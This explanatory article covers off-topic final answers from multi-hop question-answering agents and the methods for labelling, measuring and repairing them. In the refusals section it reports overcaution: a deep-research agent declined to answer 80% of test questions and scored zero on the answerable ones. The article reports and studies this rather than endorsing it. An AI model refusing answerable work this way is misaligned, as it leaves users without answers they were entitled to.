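# Off-topic answers from language-model agents on multi-hop questions: how they arise, how to find the cause and how to repair them

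## How an agent answers a multi-hop question, and what makes an answer off-topic

A multi-hop question requires joining two or more facts, usually from different documents. For example, to answer "In which year was David Beckham's wife born?", someone who doesn't already know the answer has to find out who his wife is and then when she was born. Each of these facts, or steps from fact to fact, is a hop. Victoria Beckham is the bridge entity because she links the two hops but is not named in the question. The term comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which used a similar question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter, where the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

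Language models usually answer multi-hop questions as agents. A program calls the model repeatedly, runs the searches it requests and returns the results until the model gives an answer. One search is rarely enough, because search engines commonly rank passages by their similarity to the query, and a passage about a bridge entity may have little in common with the question. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a question about where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed his band. Searching for the whole question returns passages about greyhound dogs, a model of coach and a person called Darling. The useful passages are about Kevin Drew, who made the album, and Toronto, where he formed his band, but the question mentions neither.

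The agent splits the question into simpler sub-questions, a step called decomposition. Its answers to these are called intermediate answers. In the last step, composition, the agent forms a final answer from the original question, the intermediate answers and the evidence. Sometimes the final answer is the wrong kind of thing, such as a name when the question calls for a year. In *Dr3*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this problem the off-topic answer and reported that it accounted for about a third of the wrong answers in their sample, which came from models now long superseded.

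### One question through the pipeline

The agent that Gao and colleagues studied is a variant of the design that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). A ReAct agent repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation. The thought is free text and changes nothing outside the model. The action is a call to a tool, and the observation is whatever the tool returns. For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave the model only three actions. It could search Wikipedia for a page by name, look up a string within the page, or finish with an answer. A search returned the page's first five sentences, or five similar titles if there was no such page. They deliberately kept the tools weak so that the model would have to find the right page by reasoning.

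For anyone trying to find out why a run failed, the awkward part is the thought. One thought may lay out a plan for the whole question. Another may pull a date from a passage, reword a search that found nothing, or write the final answer, and a single thought often does two of these jobs at once. Gao and colleagues therefore rearranged the format into what they call ReAct+, which puts planning, the reading of each passage and the final composition under separate headings. A clean run on the Beckham question would leave a record along these lines:

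| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Decomposition | Find David Beckham's wife, then find the year of her birth |
| Task 1 | Find David Beckham's wife |
| Action 1 | Search for "David Beckham wife" |
| Observation 1 | A passage mentioning his marriage in 1999 to Victoria Adams of the Spice Girls |
| Conclusion 1 | David Beckham's wife is Victoria Beckham |
| Task 2 | Find the year of Victoria Beckham's birth |
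| Action 2 | Search for "Victoria Beckham" |
| Observation 2 | A passage giving her date of birth as 17 April 1974 |
| Conclusion 2 | Victoria Beckham was born in 1974 |
| Composition | His wife is Victoria Beckham, who was born in 1974, so the answer is 1974 |
| Final answer | 1974 |

A trace is the full record of a run. *Dr3* represents each sub-question in a trace as a set of four items, (*t*, *a*, *o*, *c*), for task, action, observation and conclusion. An ordinary ReAct thought at step *i* combines the conclusion *c* of step *i* − 1 with the task *t* of step *i*. The first thought contains the decomposition and the first task, and the last contains the final conclusion and the composition. ReAct+ separates these parts, which did not reduce accuracy. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, it reached 31.0% exact match, against 30.8% for plain ReAct. Exact match is the share of answers identical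 to the dataset's own, ignoring capital letters, punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Action 2 in the table depends on conclusion 1. If the agent had concluded that Beckham was married to someone else, the second search could have returned a good passage about the wrong woman. This dependence also makes long questions hard. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) calculates that if a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *k* hops right with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At 90% per hop, the limit is 81% for two hops and about 66% for four.

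The number of sub-questions in a trace can differ from the number of hops. In the worked example in the ReAct+ prompt, the task is to find whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. The first search returns a passage about the character and the actor who voices him, and conclusion 1 records that it has nothing on the name. The second sub-question repeats the task with a reworded search and finds Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous, so the agent uses two sub-questions to find one missing fact. Gao and colleagues allowed at most seven sub-questions in a row, following Yao and colleagues, who had seen no gain from a longer limit. Fewer than 1% of the HotpotQA runs that ended in a correct answer had needed all seven steps.

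### When an answer is off-topic

Now suppose that the last line of the Beckham trace had come out differently.

If the agent answers "1975", it has given David Beckham's own year of birth. This answer is wrong but on-topic, because it is a year and a reader who did not know the facts would have no reason to reject it.

If the agent answers "Victoria Beckham", every fact in its trace may be right, but it has returned the bridge entity, an intermediate answer, as the final one. The answer is off-topic because a person's name cannot answer a question that begins "In which year".

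Gao and colleagues' own example, "Barack Obama", is off-topic for the same reason, although its trace would probably look quite different. "Victoria Beckham" appears in the trace as conclusion 1, whereas a reader would have to search for the origin of "Barack Obama", which might be a stray passage or the model's invention.

An off-topic answer is a final answer that could not be an answer to the question asked, whatever the facts are. Gao and colleagues define it more loosely, as an answer irrelevant to the original question, but their automatic check uses much the same test. Its instructions are to work out the possible answers and then see whether the given answer is one of them. Every off-topic answer is wrong, because the gold answer, the one that the makers of a dataset supply as correct, is always among the possible answers. Many wrong answers are still on-topic, because a question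 usually has many possible answers. For example, dozens of years could be the birth year of a footballer's wife, and all but one of them are wrong.

A person can therefore often recognise an off-topic answer without knowing the right one, though this takes some general knowledge. *Dr3* includes a question about which languages the son of Sacagawea spoke, to which the model answered "Edinburgh". The reader has to know that Edinburgh is a city to see that this is off-topic. Checking that the answer is the right type of thing is not always enough. Another question asked which of two films came out more recently, *The Secret Life of Pets 2* or *Love Me Deadly*. The model answered "Lover 3", which could pass for a film title but is off-topic because it is neither of the two films.

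The term "off-topic" can also describe a search query. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence (2026)* labels a query "off_topic" when it concerns a subject that no hop requires. An agent can make such a query, recover, and still give a good answer, and it can also give an off-topic answer after searching sensibly throughout.

### Types of question

The Beckham question is a bridge question, so the agent must identify an unnamed entity, the bridge entity, before it can look up the answer. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) give the example of asking who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*, where the bridge entity is Summit Entertainment. They call this type "compositional", and *Self-Critique Guided Iterative Reasoning for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2025) treats "bridge" and "compositional"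 as equivalent.

A comparison question compares two or more things, as in "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" It has no bridge entity, so the agent can look the things up in any order. The possible answers are named in the question, or are yes and no when the question asks whether the things are alike.

Bridge-comparison questions combine the two. To answer "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" an agent has to find both directors and their dates of birth, compare the dates, and then go back from the director to the movie. The agent has found two directors' names by then, but either would be off-topic as an answer because the question asks for a movie.

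In an inference question, a single relation in the wording stands for two relations in the evidence. Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather is his mother's father, so the path runs through Nancy Hanks Lincoln to James Hanks. Ho and colleagues class inference questions as a subtype of bridge question, but the wording gives less of a hint that there is a bridge to find. Inference questions also show why the label "off-topic" describes an answer and not the mistake behind it. Another question from Ho and colleagues asks for the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter. The correct answer is the 5th Earl, but an agent that stops one hop early will answer with the father, the 6th Earl. The same mistake produces the off-topic answer "Victoria Beckham" to the Beckham question, but here the wrong answer is still on-topic, because nothing in the question rules out the 6th Earl as the grandfather.

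### The test sets

Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's 112,779 bridge and comparison questions from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Yang and colleagues looked at 100 of the answers and found that 30% were people and only 9% were dates, so the Beckham question is not quite typical. 2WikiMultiHopQA has 192,606 questions of all four types. Ho and colleagues generated them from templates, using Wikipedia and Wikidata, a structured database of facts.

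Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue, a dataset of about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, by chaining single-hop questions, so each question comes with a gold decomposition. One of the longer questions asks when Napoleon occupied the city where a certain woman died, and identifies her only as the mother of the woman who introduced the Louis XVI style at court. The daughter is Marie Antoinette, her mother is Maria Theresa, who died in Vienna, and Napoleon occupied Vienna in 1805.

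Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue this way because models could often answer questions in older datasets without making all the hops. For example, one HotpotQA question is about the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* and his famous satirical novel. A model can answer it without identifying the author as Kurt Vonnegut, because the accompanying passages mention only one person best known for a satirical novel. A correct final answer on the older datasets is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it were sound. To prevent such shortcuts in MuSiQue, they removed pairs of questions where a trained model could answer the second with the answer to the first blanked out.

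BrowseComp is a newer and much harder set. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents (2025)* describes it as 1,266 questions that are challenging to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify. Agents have since improved on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.2% in July 2026, the top score on Steel.dev's leaderboard. A variant called BrowseComp-Plus pairs 830 questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators marked the documents that matter for each question. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, chose this variant because the marks let them check at every search whether an agent had found what it needed.

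### From fixed pipelines to search agents

The ReAct+ agent of 2023 followed a set order. It first split the question into sub-questions, then ran one search for each, and then composed its answer within a limit of seven. A present-day search agent has more freedom. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that must repeatedly decide what to search for next, which source to inspect and when to stop. At minimum, its tools are a web search, a command to fetch a page and a command to stop.

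Runs have grown longer accordingly. Liu and Zhu gave six agents up to 128 turns per question on BrowseComp-Plus, and the median number of searches ranged from 14 to 33 across agents. The search agent in *Rufus-Air (2026)*, a recipe for training open models, could make up to 200 tool calls and averaged about 75 tool-using turns on BrowseComp. *TurnOPD (2026)* sets a limit of 50 turns even for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where most questions need only a few look-ups.

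Agents still largely use ReAct's loop. *OpenSaC (2026)* describes alternating reasoning with single searches and page reads as the conventional approach, and proposes grouping these operations into programs when the model has no new decision to make between them. The old difficulty with thoughts therefore remains, now in much longer traces. A free-running agent doesn't have to write down a decomposition or label its sub-questions, so a person reading the trace may have to infer both from the queries. An agent may also issue several queries in one turn, so a single turn can serve two different hops. GLM 5.1, the most accurate of the six agents that Liu and Zhu compared, issued nearly two queries per search turn.

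Some systems still use explicit pipelines. In *PRISMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one component writes all the sub-questions in advance, with placeholders for answers that are still missing. To find the capital of the country that Lyon belongs to, it first asks for the country and then for the capital of the first answer. Another component checks each answer, including whether it is the right type, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when". Kang and Li's system has no advance plan and writes one sub-question at a time. Each sub-question must name everything it asks about, so the second step of the Beckham question would have to read "In which year was Victoria Beckham born?" and not "In which year was she born?" Both systems keep their sub-questions and intermediate answers as separate entries, much as ReAct+ did.

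## Deciding whether an answer is off-topic

To label an answer, a person needs the question and the final answer but not the trace. They first write down what kinds of answer the question allows, then check whether the given answer fits one of them. The Beckham question allows a year, or a date that includes one.

The prompt for Gao and colleagues' automatic check follows the same order and has the model write out its reasoning about the possible answers before it gives a verdict. In the prompt's worked example, the question is "When was the Man Falls in Love born on?" and the answer is "July 5, 1984". The reasoning lists a year, a date or a time range as acceptable answers, and the verdict is yes. The question makes little sense, but this doesn't matter because any date would be on-topic.

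Since the procedure doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, it still works when the gold answer is wrong. Another of Gao and colleagues' examples asks for the birth year of the artist behind the pop song "Tunak". They list 1997 as the gold answer and label the model's answer, 1967, as incorrect but on-topic. The singer, Daler Mehndi, was born in 1967, so "incorrect" seems to be a mistake, but "on-topic" is right either way. Faulty gold answers are common enough to matter. *GRASP* (2026), which describes a search agent, reports a manual check of 50 MuSiQue answers marked wrong. In six, the gold answer was for a different thing with the same name as the one in the question.

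### Hard cases

Some questions rule out particular answers of the right type, as with "Lover 3". When a question offers two options, the list of possible answers should contain only those two names. A question can also exclude a single answer. If it asks which Spice Girl other than Victoria Beckham released a certain record, "Victoria Beckham" is off-topic even though she was a Spice Girl.

Labellers should not use facts from outside the question to shorten the list of on-topic answers. "1874" is an on-topic but wrong answer to the Beckham question, and it seems absurd only because the reader knows that David Beckham is alive. Labellers can use general knowledge to tell what kind of thing an answer is, but if they also use it to strike out implausible answers, they have no obvious place to stop and will end up marking answers for correctness.

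Precision causes more disagreement. If the question asks for a year, "17 April 1974" is on-topic because it contains the year. "The 1970s" is harder to label, because it clearly attempts the right question but gives a decade instead of a year. *GRASP* lists answering at the wrong level of detail as one of four recurring causes of its agent's reasoning errors, and has no off-topic category. By the strict definition, "the 1970s" is off-topic. A team could reasonably label it on-topic, but should decide before labelling starts.

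An intermediate answer sometimes has the right type by luck, as the 6th Earl of Exeter did. It should be labelled on-topic even if the trace shows that the agent stopped one hop early. Such answers add to the count of wrong answers but not to the count of off-topic ones. When Gao and colleagues sampled 30 questions of each type from 2WikiMultiHopQA, inference questions had the lowest share of off-topic answers and the highest share of wrong ones. A low off-topic rate on inference questions, such as those about family relations, is therefore weak evidence that the agent answers them correctly.

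Refusals need their own label. "I could not find her year of birth" is not a possible answer to "In which year", so the strict procedure would label it off-topic. But it doesn't mislead anyone, and sometimes it is the right response. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 short-answer questions, half of them altered so that no answer existed. An open-source agent from Salesforce reported no answer for 80% of the 50. It scored 80% on the unanswerable questions, where refusing was correct, and zero on the answerable ones. Anyone who counted its refusals as off-topic would conclude that it constantly misread questions, when its fault was excessive caution.

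### Why the usual scores miss the difference

Exact match gives "1975" and "Victoria Beckham" the same score, zero. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the gold answer, and *R* is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the answer, then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The partial credit doesn't track whether an answer is on-topic, as some invented answers show:

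| Question asks for | Gold answer | Answer given | Proper label | Exact match | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth year of Beckham's wife | 1974 | 1975 | On-topic but wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Birth year of Beckham's wife | 1974 | Victoria Beckham | Off-topic | 0 | 0 |
| Birth year of Beckham's wife | 1974 | Victoria Beckham was born in 1974 | Correct | 0 | 0.29 |
| Languages of Sacagawea's son | French and English | French Canada | Off-topic | 0 | 0.40 |
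| Grandfather of the 7th Earl | 5th Earl of Exeter | 6th Earl of Exeter | On-topic but wrong | 0 | 0.75 |

The off-topic "French Canada" scores higher than a correct answer that happens to be a full sentence.

Many evaluations now use a language model to compare the answer with the gold answer, which also works when the answer is a full sentence. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained models to do this, and most of the models agreed with the reference labels more than 95% of the time, even when the answer came at the end of a long chain of reasoning. However, this method still only labels answers as correct or incorrect.

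Some judges may also accept off-topic answers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses a judge prompted to check whether the gold answer is present in the response. If the gold answer were 1974, a response that ended "She was born in 1974, so the answer is Victoria Beckham" would probably pass, because it contains 1974.

### How common off-topic answers were in 2023

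Gao and colleagues therefore had to count off-topic answers by hand. They labelled 500 random cases from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, 100 for each combination of dataset, model, prompt and method they tried. The estimate that about a third of wrong answers are off-topic comes from this sample, and the problem occurred in more than one dataset and model.

Their figures include one agent, ReAct+, which ran on OpenAI's text-davinci-002 in September 2023 and answered questions from HotpotQA. According to the hand labels, 23.09% of its answers were off-topic, which corresponds to 115 of 498. The agent answered 155 questions correctly and 343 incorrectly, so off-topic answers made up 34% of the wrong ones. The overall rate was this high because the agent was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

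The off-topic share of wrong answers depends on what counts as wrong. The 155 correct answers are those that matched the gold answer exactly. Gao and colleagues also report a looser score, which accepts any answer that contains the gold answer and is 5.6 percentage points higher, or about 28 answers. If all of those were correct, the off-topic share would rise to about 37%. "About a third" is a fair summary, but the share isn't known to the nearest percentage point.

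### An automatic check, worked through

Labelling by hand is slow, and an agent in use has no person to do it. Gao and colleagues' check gives the question and the answer to a language model, with the prompt described above, and gets back a yes or a no. They compared its verdicts with the hand labels on HotpotQA. It had an accuracy of 92.77%, a precision of 83.76% (the share of flagged answers that really were off-topic) and a recall of 85.21% (the share of off-topic answers that it flagged). These percentages imply roughly the following counts:

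| | Off-topic by hand | On-topic by hand | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the check | 98 | 19 | 117 |
| Passed by the check | 17 | 364 | 381 |
| Total | 115 | 383 | 498 |

Accuracy is the least informative of the three figures, because a check that passed every answer would agree with the hand labels on 383 of the 498 answers (77%) without finding any off-topic ones. Precision and recall are more informative, and both are fairly good here. The check found about six in seven of the off-topic answers, and about one in six of its flags was a false alarm.

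Gao and colleagues also compared the verdicts with whether each answer was correct. The check passed 151 of the 155 correct answers and flagged 114 of the 343 wrong ones, or 33%. A perfect off-topic check would have flagged about as many wrong answers, because only about 115 of them were off-topic. The rest were years, people and films of the right kind but were still wrong, which can't be detected from the question alone.

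For someone running an agent, a flag is therefore much more informative than a pass. Of the 118 flagged answers in this second comparison (one more than the percentages imply), 114 were wrong, so a flag is strong evidence that an answer should not go out. Most of the false alarms also did little harm, because those answers were on-topic but still wrong. A pass is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since 40% of the 380 answers that passed were correct, compared with 31% of all answers.

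The check's precision would be lower for an agent that rarely goes off-topic. Suppose only 3% of an agent's answers were off-topic, and the check had the same recall and still wrongly flagged 5% of on-topic answers. In 1,000 answers, it would catch about 26 of the 30 off-topic ones and raise about 48 false alarms, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. A stronger model would presumably be a better checker than text-davinci-002, but a team should measure this on its own agent's answers before letting a flag trigger anything that takes much time or compute.

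The check also becomes a biased measure once it has been used for repairs. Before any repairs, it gave an off-topic rate of 23.69%, close to the 23.09% found by hand. Gao and colleagues then had the agent revise each flagged answer until it passed the check or there was nothing left to revise. Afterwards, the check gave a rate of 7.42%, while hand labelling gave 10.24%. The repairs removed off-topic answers that the check could detect, so the ones it missed made up a larger share of those that remained. Measuring the effect of a repair requires either hand labels or a check that wasn't used in the repair.

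### No newer count

No one appears to have published a comparable count for models from 2025 or 2026, and the old figure can't substitute for one. Newer models give fewer wrong answers of every kind, so the share that is off-topic would fall only if off-topic answers had declined faster than the others. That seems likely to me for plain mismatches, such as giving a name when the question asks for a year, but it is a guess.

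Recent studies sort wrong answers in other ways. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) compares the number of hops in a model's reasoning with the number the question requires, and notes whether each hop is correct. "Victoria Beckham" could fit two of its categories. If the model found the year and then returned the wrong item, all the hops are correct and only the final answer is wrong. If it stopped after identifying the wife, it made too few hops. Both categories also contain on-topic answers, so readers can't calculate the off-topic share from the totals. *GRASP* has the same drawback, since it attributes 13 of its 50 errors to planning and 23 to misjudging evidence that was sufficient. Anyone who still has the questions and answers from such a study could label each answer as on-topic or off-topic in an afternoon or two.

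### Answer-relevance scores

Teams that build search systems often already have a similar metric. The widely used evaluation toolkit Ragas (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) includes an "answer relevance" score, defined as whether an answer directly addresses the question. Neither this score nor the off-topic label depends on whether the answer is true, but the score also penalises incomplete answers and unnecessary detail.

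The score works backwards. A language model sees the answer and writes *n* questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then turns each of these questions, and the original one, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average similarity between the original question *q* and the generated questions *q*<sub>*i*</sub>:

AR = (1/*n*) × Σ sim(*q*, *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)

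Here sim is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In an example from the toolkit's documentation, Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the question is about the date of the first Super Bowl. The answer, a full sentence stating that the first Super Bowl was held on 15 January 1967, scores 0.92.

That sentence repeats most of the question, so a model can easily work out what was asked. The documented assumption is that if an answer addresses the question, the question can probably be reconstructed from the answer alone. This is false for the short answers that multi-hop datasets require. From the correct answer, "1974", a model might generate "When did Richard Nixon resign?" From the off-topic answer, "Victoria Beckham", it might well generate "Who is David Beckham's wife?", which is much closer to the original question, so the off-topic answer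 could easily get the higher score.

Tests of the Ragas score give little reason to trust it here. Es and colleagues asked people to compare ordinary answers with deliberately incomplete ones, and the score matched people's preferences 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But this tested completeness, and the answers were not bare names and dates. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) ran a more relevant test by replacing some of HotpotQA's gold answers with answers taken from elsewhere. The Ragas score classified 76.0% of cases correctly, but 70% to 90% of the answers in each test set were good, so accepting every answer would have been right about 80% of the time.

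A more recent comparison with human ratings, in *ragR* (2026), found average differences of 0.05 to 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in two of its three experiments, the human raters considered every answer fully relevant, so those experiments had no off-topic answers to detect.

Choosing a cut-off is also hard. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, scored answers from the same model with different embedding models. When the system had retrieved the right passage, the average score ranged from 0.55 to 0.90 depending on the embedding model, so a cut-off of 0.7 would accept the typical answer with one embedding model and reject it with another.

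NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* documents a reimplementation of the metric that sets the score to zero when the model judges an answer to be noncommittal, so an honest refusal such as "I could not find this" scores no better than a completely irrelevant answer. For short answers, asking a model directly whether the answer is a possible answer to the question is simpler and fits the problem better.

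### Long answers with several conditions

A yes-or-no label suits a report less well than an answer of a few words, because a long answer can address the question in general and still ignore part of it. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, call this "intent hallucination", which they define as failing to address the words and actions in a request, either by omitting some of them or by responding to something the request did not contain. In their example of omission, someone asks for three explorers from Spain who sailed around the world, and the model includes Ferdinand Magellan, noting that he was born in Portugal. In their example of misinterpretation, someone asks for a summary of an article without supplying it, and the model summarises an article it has made up.

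Their method checks one condition at a time. A language model splits the request into conditions and sorts them into three groups. Place, time, subject and action are mandatory, qualifiers and quantities are important, and anything else, such as an exclusion, is optional. The model then decides whether the response meets each condition, and the score is

10 × (total weight of the conditions met) ÷ (total weight of all conditions)

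Grouping conditions by importance can give a wrong answer a high score. Take a request for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. Suppose that mandatory, important and optional conditions have illustrative weights of 3, 2 and 1. The three mandatory conditions (being European explorers, having sailed around the world and having done so before the 18th century) contribute 9 points, the number of explorers contributes 2 and the exclusion contributes 1. A list that includes Francis Drake, who was born in England, but meets every other condition gets 11 of 12 points, or 9.2 out of 10. Hao and colleagues treat 9 and above as strong adherence, although this list is wrong. Keeping the verdict on each condition is therefore more useful than relying on the total.

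The Drake example is also on-topic by the definition used for short answers, since only a fact about his birthplace rules him out. Checking conditions one by one therefore also catches wrong answers that are on-topic, but it requires more knowledge.

Hao and colleagues tested seven non-reasoning models from 2024 or earlier. On factual questions, between 20% and 57% of responses met every condition. When the request depended on a missing document, so the right response was to point this out, the figure was between 4% and 29%. They report that models did worse as the number of conditions grew. This was usually true, but Llama 3 70B did better on the harder questions in two of three subject areas.

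A model that graded condition by condition gave scores much closer to human scores than a model asked only to rate the response from 1 to 10 (mean squared error 0.50, against 4.72). The comparison favoured the condition-by-condition method, however, because the human graders used the same scheme. It shows that a model can apply the scheme much as a person does, but not whether people grading without it would give similar scores.

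Zhan and colleagues extended the idea to deep-research agents, which search at length and then write a report. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, examines the agent's actions as well as what it writes. A language model judges whether each planned action departs from the request. The evaluator also splits the request into conditions, matches each action to the conditions that it helps with, and counts any condition that no action addressed as neglected. The score for intent hallucination adds two shares:

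(deviating actions ÷ all actions) + (neglected conditions ÷ all conditions)

If an agent takes 40 actions, one of which deviates, and neglects one of five conditions, it scores 0.025 + 0.2 = 0.225. A single neglected condition counts for as much as eight deviating actions, so the two parts are best read separately:

| Agent | Deviating actions | Neglected conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
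| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Perplexity | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.004 | 0.19 |
| Salesforce | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Grok, the sixth agent in the study, has no intent score because its web interface doesn't show its planning. Among the other five, fewer than 4% of actions were unrelated to the request. Leaving out a condition was more common than doing something unrelated in all five, though only slightly for OpenAI's agent.

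These figures are not estimates of how often the agents fail in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues selected hard questions. They ran two other agents on a larger pool, kept the 75 questions that produced the most hallucinations of all kinds, and added the 25 unanswerable ones. The evidence for the scoring is also limited. Two people annotated 20 runs with good agreement (kappa 0.83), but the researchers then used those labels to refine the evaluator over three rounds, so the runs are not an independent test of it.

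The neglect score also measures the agent's effort, not the result. An agent would get full marks for a condition it searched for even if it forgot that condition when writing the report, and would lose marks for a condition it met by luck. Finding out whether the final report answers the question still requires checking it against the list of conditions.

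## Splitting the question: lost conditions and missing names

An agent can lose part of the question before it has searched for anything. Gao and colleagues blamed decomposition for 31% of the off-topic answers they examined, because the model had either misunderstood the question or lost a keyword while splitting it. Later work describes two more faults: sub-questions that lack a name to search for, and splits that are too coarse or too fine. On the Beckham question, the faults might look like this:

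| Fault | Sub-questions in the trace | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The thing asked for is missing | Who is David Beckham's wife? | "Victoria Beckham", which is off-topic |
| A condition is missing | In which year was David Beckham born? | "1975", which is on-topic but wrong |
| A name is missing | Who is David Beckham's wife? In which year was she born? | The second search may return a passage about any woman |
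| Too coarse | In which year was David Beckham's wife born? | Passages about David Beckham that may not give her birth year |
| Too fine | Who is David Beckham? Is he married? When did he marry? Whom did he marry? When was Victoria Beckham born? | Three needless searches, each of which can go wrong |

Comparing only the final answer with the question can't reveal that the plan left out "wife", because the answer is still a year. To find the omission, someone has to compare the plan itself with the question.

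### Plans that answer a different question

Gao and colleagues' prompt for repairing decompositions includes an almost correct plan for the question "Is Level 3 Communications headquartered further west than Advanced Micro Devices?" The plan is to find both headquarters and then identify which company is further west. An agent that follows this plan perfectly will answer with the name of a company, which is off-topic because the question calls for yes or no.

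One of their traces shows the opposite mistake, in which a condition becomes the thing asked for. The question was which member of both the College and Pro Football Halls of Fame was general manager of the Baltimore Ravens when Philip Savage was director of player personnel under him. The plan was to find the general manager and then check whether he was in both halls of fame. The agent correctly found that he was Ozzie Newsome and that he was in both, but it answered "Yes" instead of giving his name.

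Every intermediate answer in that trace is true, so checking only for false statements won't reveal the fault. The fault is easier to see in the plan's last task, which has a yes-or-no answer even though the question should be answered with a person.

A plan can also use the wrong relation. Kang and Li asked LogicRAG, a system that plans its sub-questions in advance, who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. Following its plan, LogicRAG looked up the label of the theme's composer and never identified the guitarist, so it named the owner of the wrong label.

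Kang and Li's own system, DeFT-RAG, made a similar mistake on a question about when Barcelona signed the player whose goals had been compared to Lionel Messi's. It correctly identified Diego Maradona, but then asked for his date of birth. The final answer, "30 October 1984", was wrong but on-topic, because it was a date. If the system had asked for his place of birth instead, its answer would probably have been off-topic. Kang and Li suspect that the mistake was partly due to their prompt, which includes an instruction to ask for dates of birth when a question compares ages.

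### A pronoun where a name should be

A sub-question can ask for the right fact and still fail as a search query. *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What was the home city of this author?" A person reading the trace can tell which author is meant, but the search engine receives only the query, so it has no basis for favouring passages about that author.

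To measure the effect, they sampled 300 questions from each of MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, and compared searches for the first and second sub-questions. They measured recall as the share of the needed passages that appeared in the top two results. They report that recall averaged 18.29% lower for the second sub-question, and found that the first usually contained a specific name while the second often didn't.

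The 18.29% is almost certainly a relative fall and not a difference in percentage points. It averages over several passage lengths, but Zhu and colleagues also give detailed figures for a single length:

| Recall in the top two results (%) | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sub-question | 55.5 | 57.5 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Second sub-question, as first written | 40.9 | 49.9 | 49.2 | 46.7 |
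| Second sub-question, with the name added | 58.8 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 58.3 |

Recall falls by an average of 9.2 points here, or 16.5% of the first sub-question's recall. A fall of 18.29 points would be about twice as large.

Adding the name raised recall by 18 points on MuSiQue, 13 on HotpotQA and 4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA (last row). This is better evidence that missing names lower recall than the difference between the first and second sub-questions, because it concerns the same hop. The difference between sub-questions doesn't prove that missing names are the cause, since second hops might be harder to search for anyway.

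Their remedy, ChainRAG, adds the name as soon as the agent knows it. One of their examples asks in which region of a country John Phan was born, and identifies the country only as that of S-Fone, a mobile phone operator. ChainRAG works through it as follows:

1. A language model splits the question in two. The first part asks for John Phan's place of birth, and the second asks "In which region of S-Fone is this place located?"
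2. The system searches for the first sub-question. It shortlists 100 sentences by similarity, and a slower, more accurate model picks the best three. The system then adds related sentences, such as those that mention the same people or places, until a language model judges that there is enough to answer or the text reaches 3,000 words.
3. The language model answers the sub-question from these sentences. The answer is Da Nang, Vietnam.
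4. The system checks the next sub-question for words such as "this", "it" and "they". If it finds one, the model rewrites the sub-question using the earlier answers, giving "In which region of S-Fone is Da Nang, Vietnam located?"
5. The system searches again with the new wording, and repeats the cycle until no sub-questions are left. It then forms the final answer from either the intermediate answers or the retrieved sentences.

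A simpler system that skipped the rewriting searched for "this place", found a passage about S-Fone's founding in Ho Chi Minh City, and gave that city as its answer. ChainRAG correctly answered the South Central Coast. Its rewritten sub-question was still clumsy, because S-Fone is a company and has no regions, but adding "Da Nang" was enough to make the search work.

When Zhu and colleagues removed the rewriting step, exact match fell from 37.0% to 26.5% on MuSiQue and from 46.0% to 42.0% on HotpotQA. It fell by only half a point on 2WikiMultiHopQA, because many of its questions split into two independent sub-questions, so the second doesn't need a name from the first.

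The rewriting does not always supply the missing name. A sub-question about "the performer" contains no pronoun, so the check as described would miss it. If the previous sub-question has no adequate answer, the system has no name to add and can only pass on a summary of what it found. Even when there is a name, the rewriting can fail. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) reports that ChainRAG recovers missing names 79.3% of the time.

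### Writing the name in from the start

Lee and Lim's system, DER-RAG, avoids the need for this repair by writing each sub-question only after the previous one has been answered. The model sees the original question and the earlier sub-questions and answers, and is instructed to use the name it has found instead of a pronoun.

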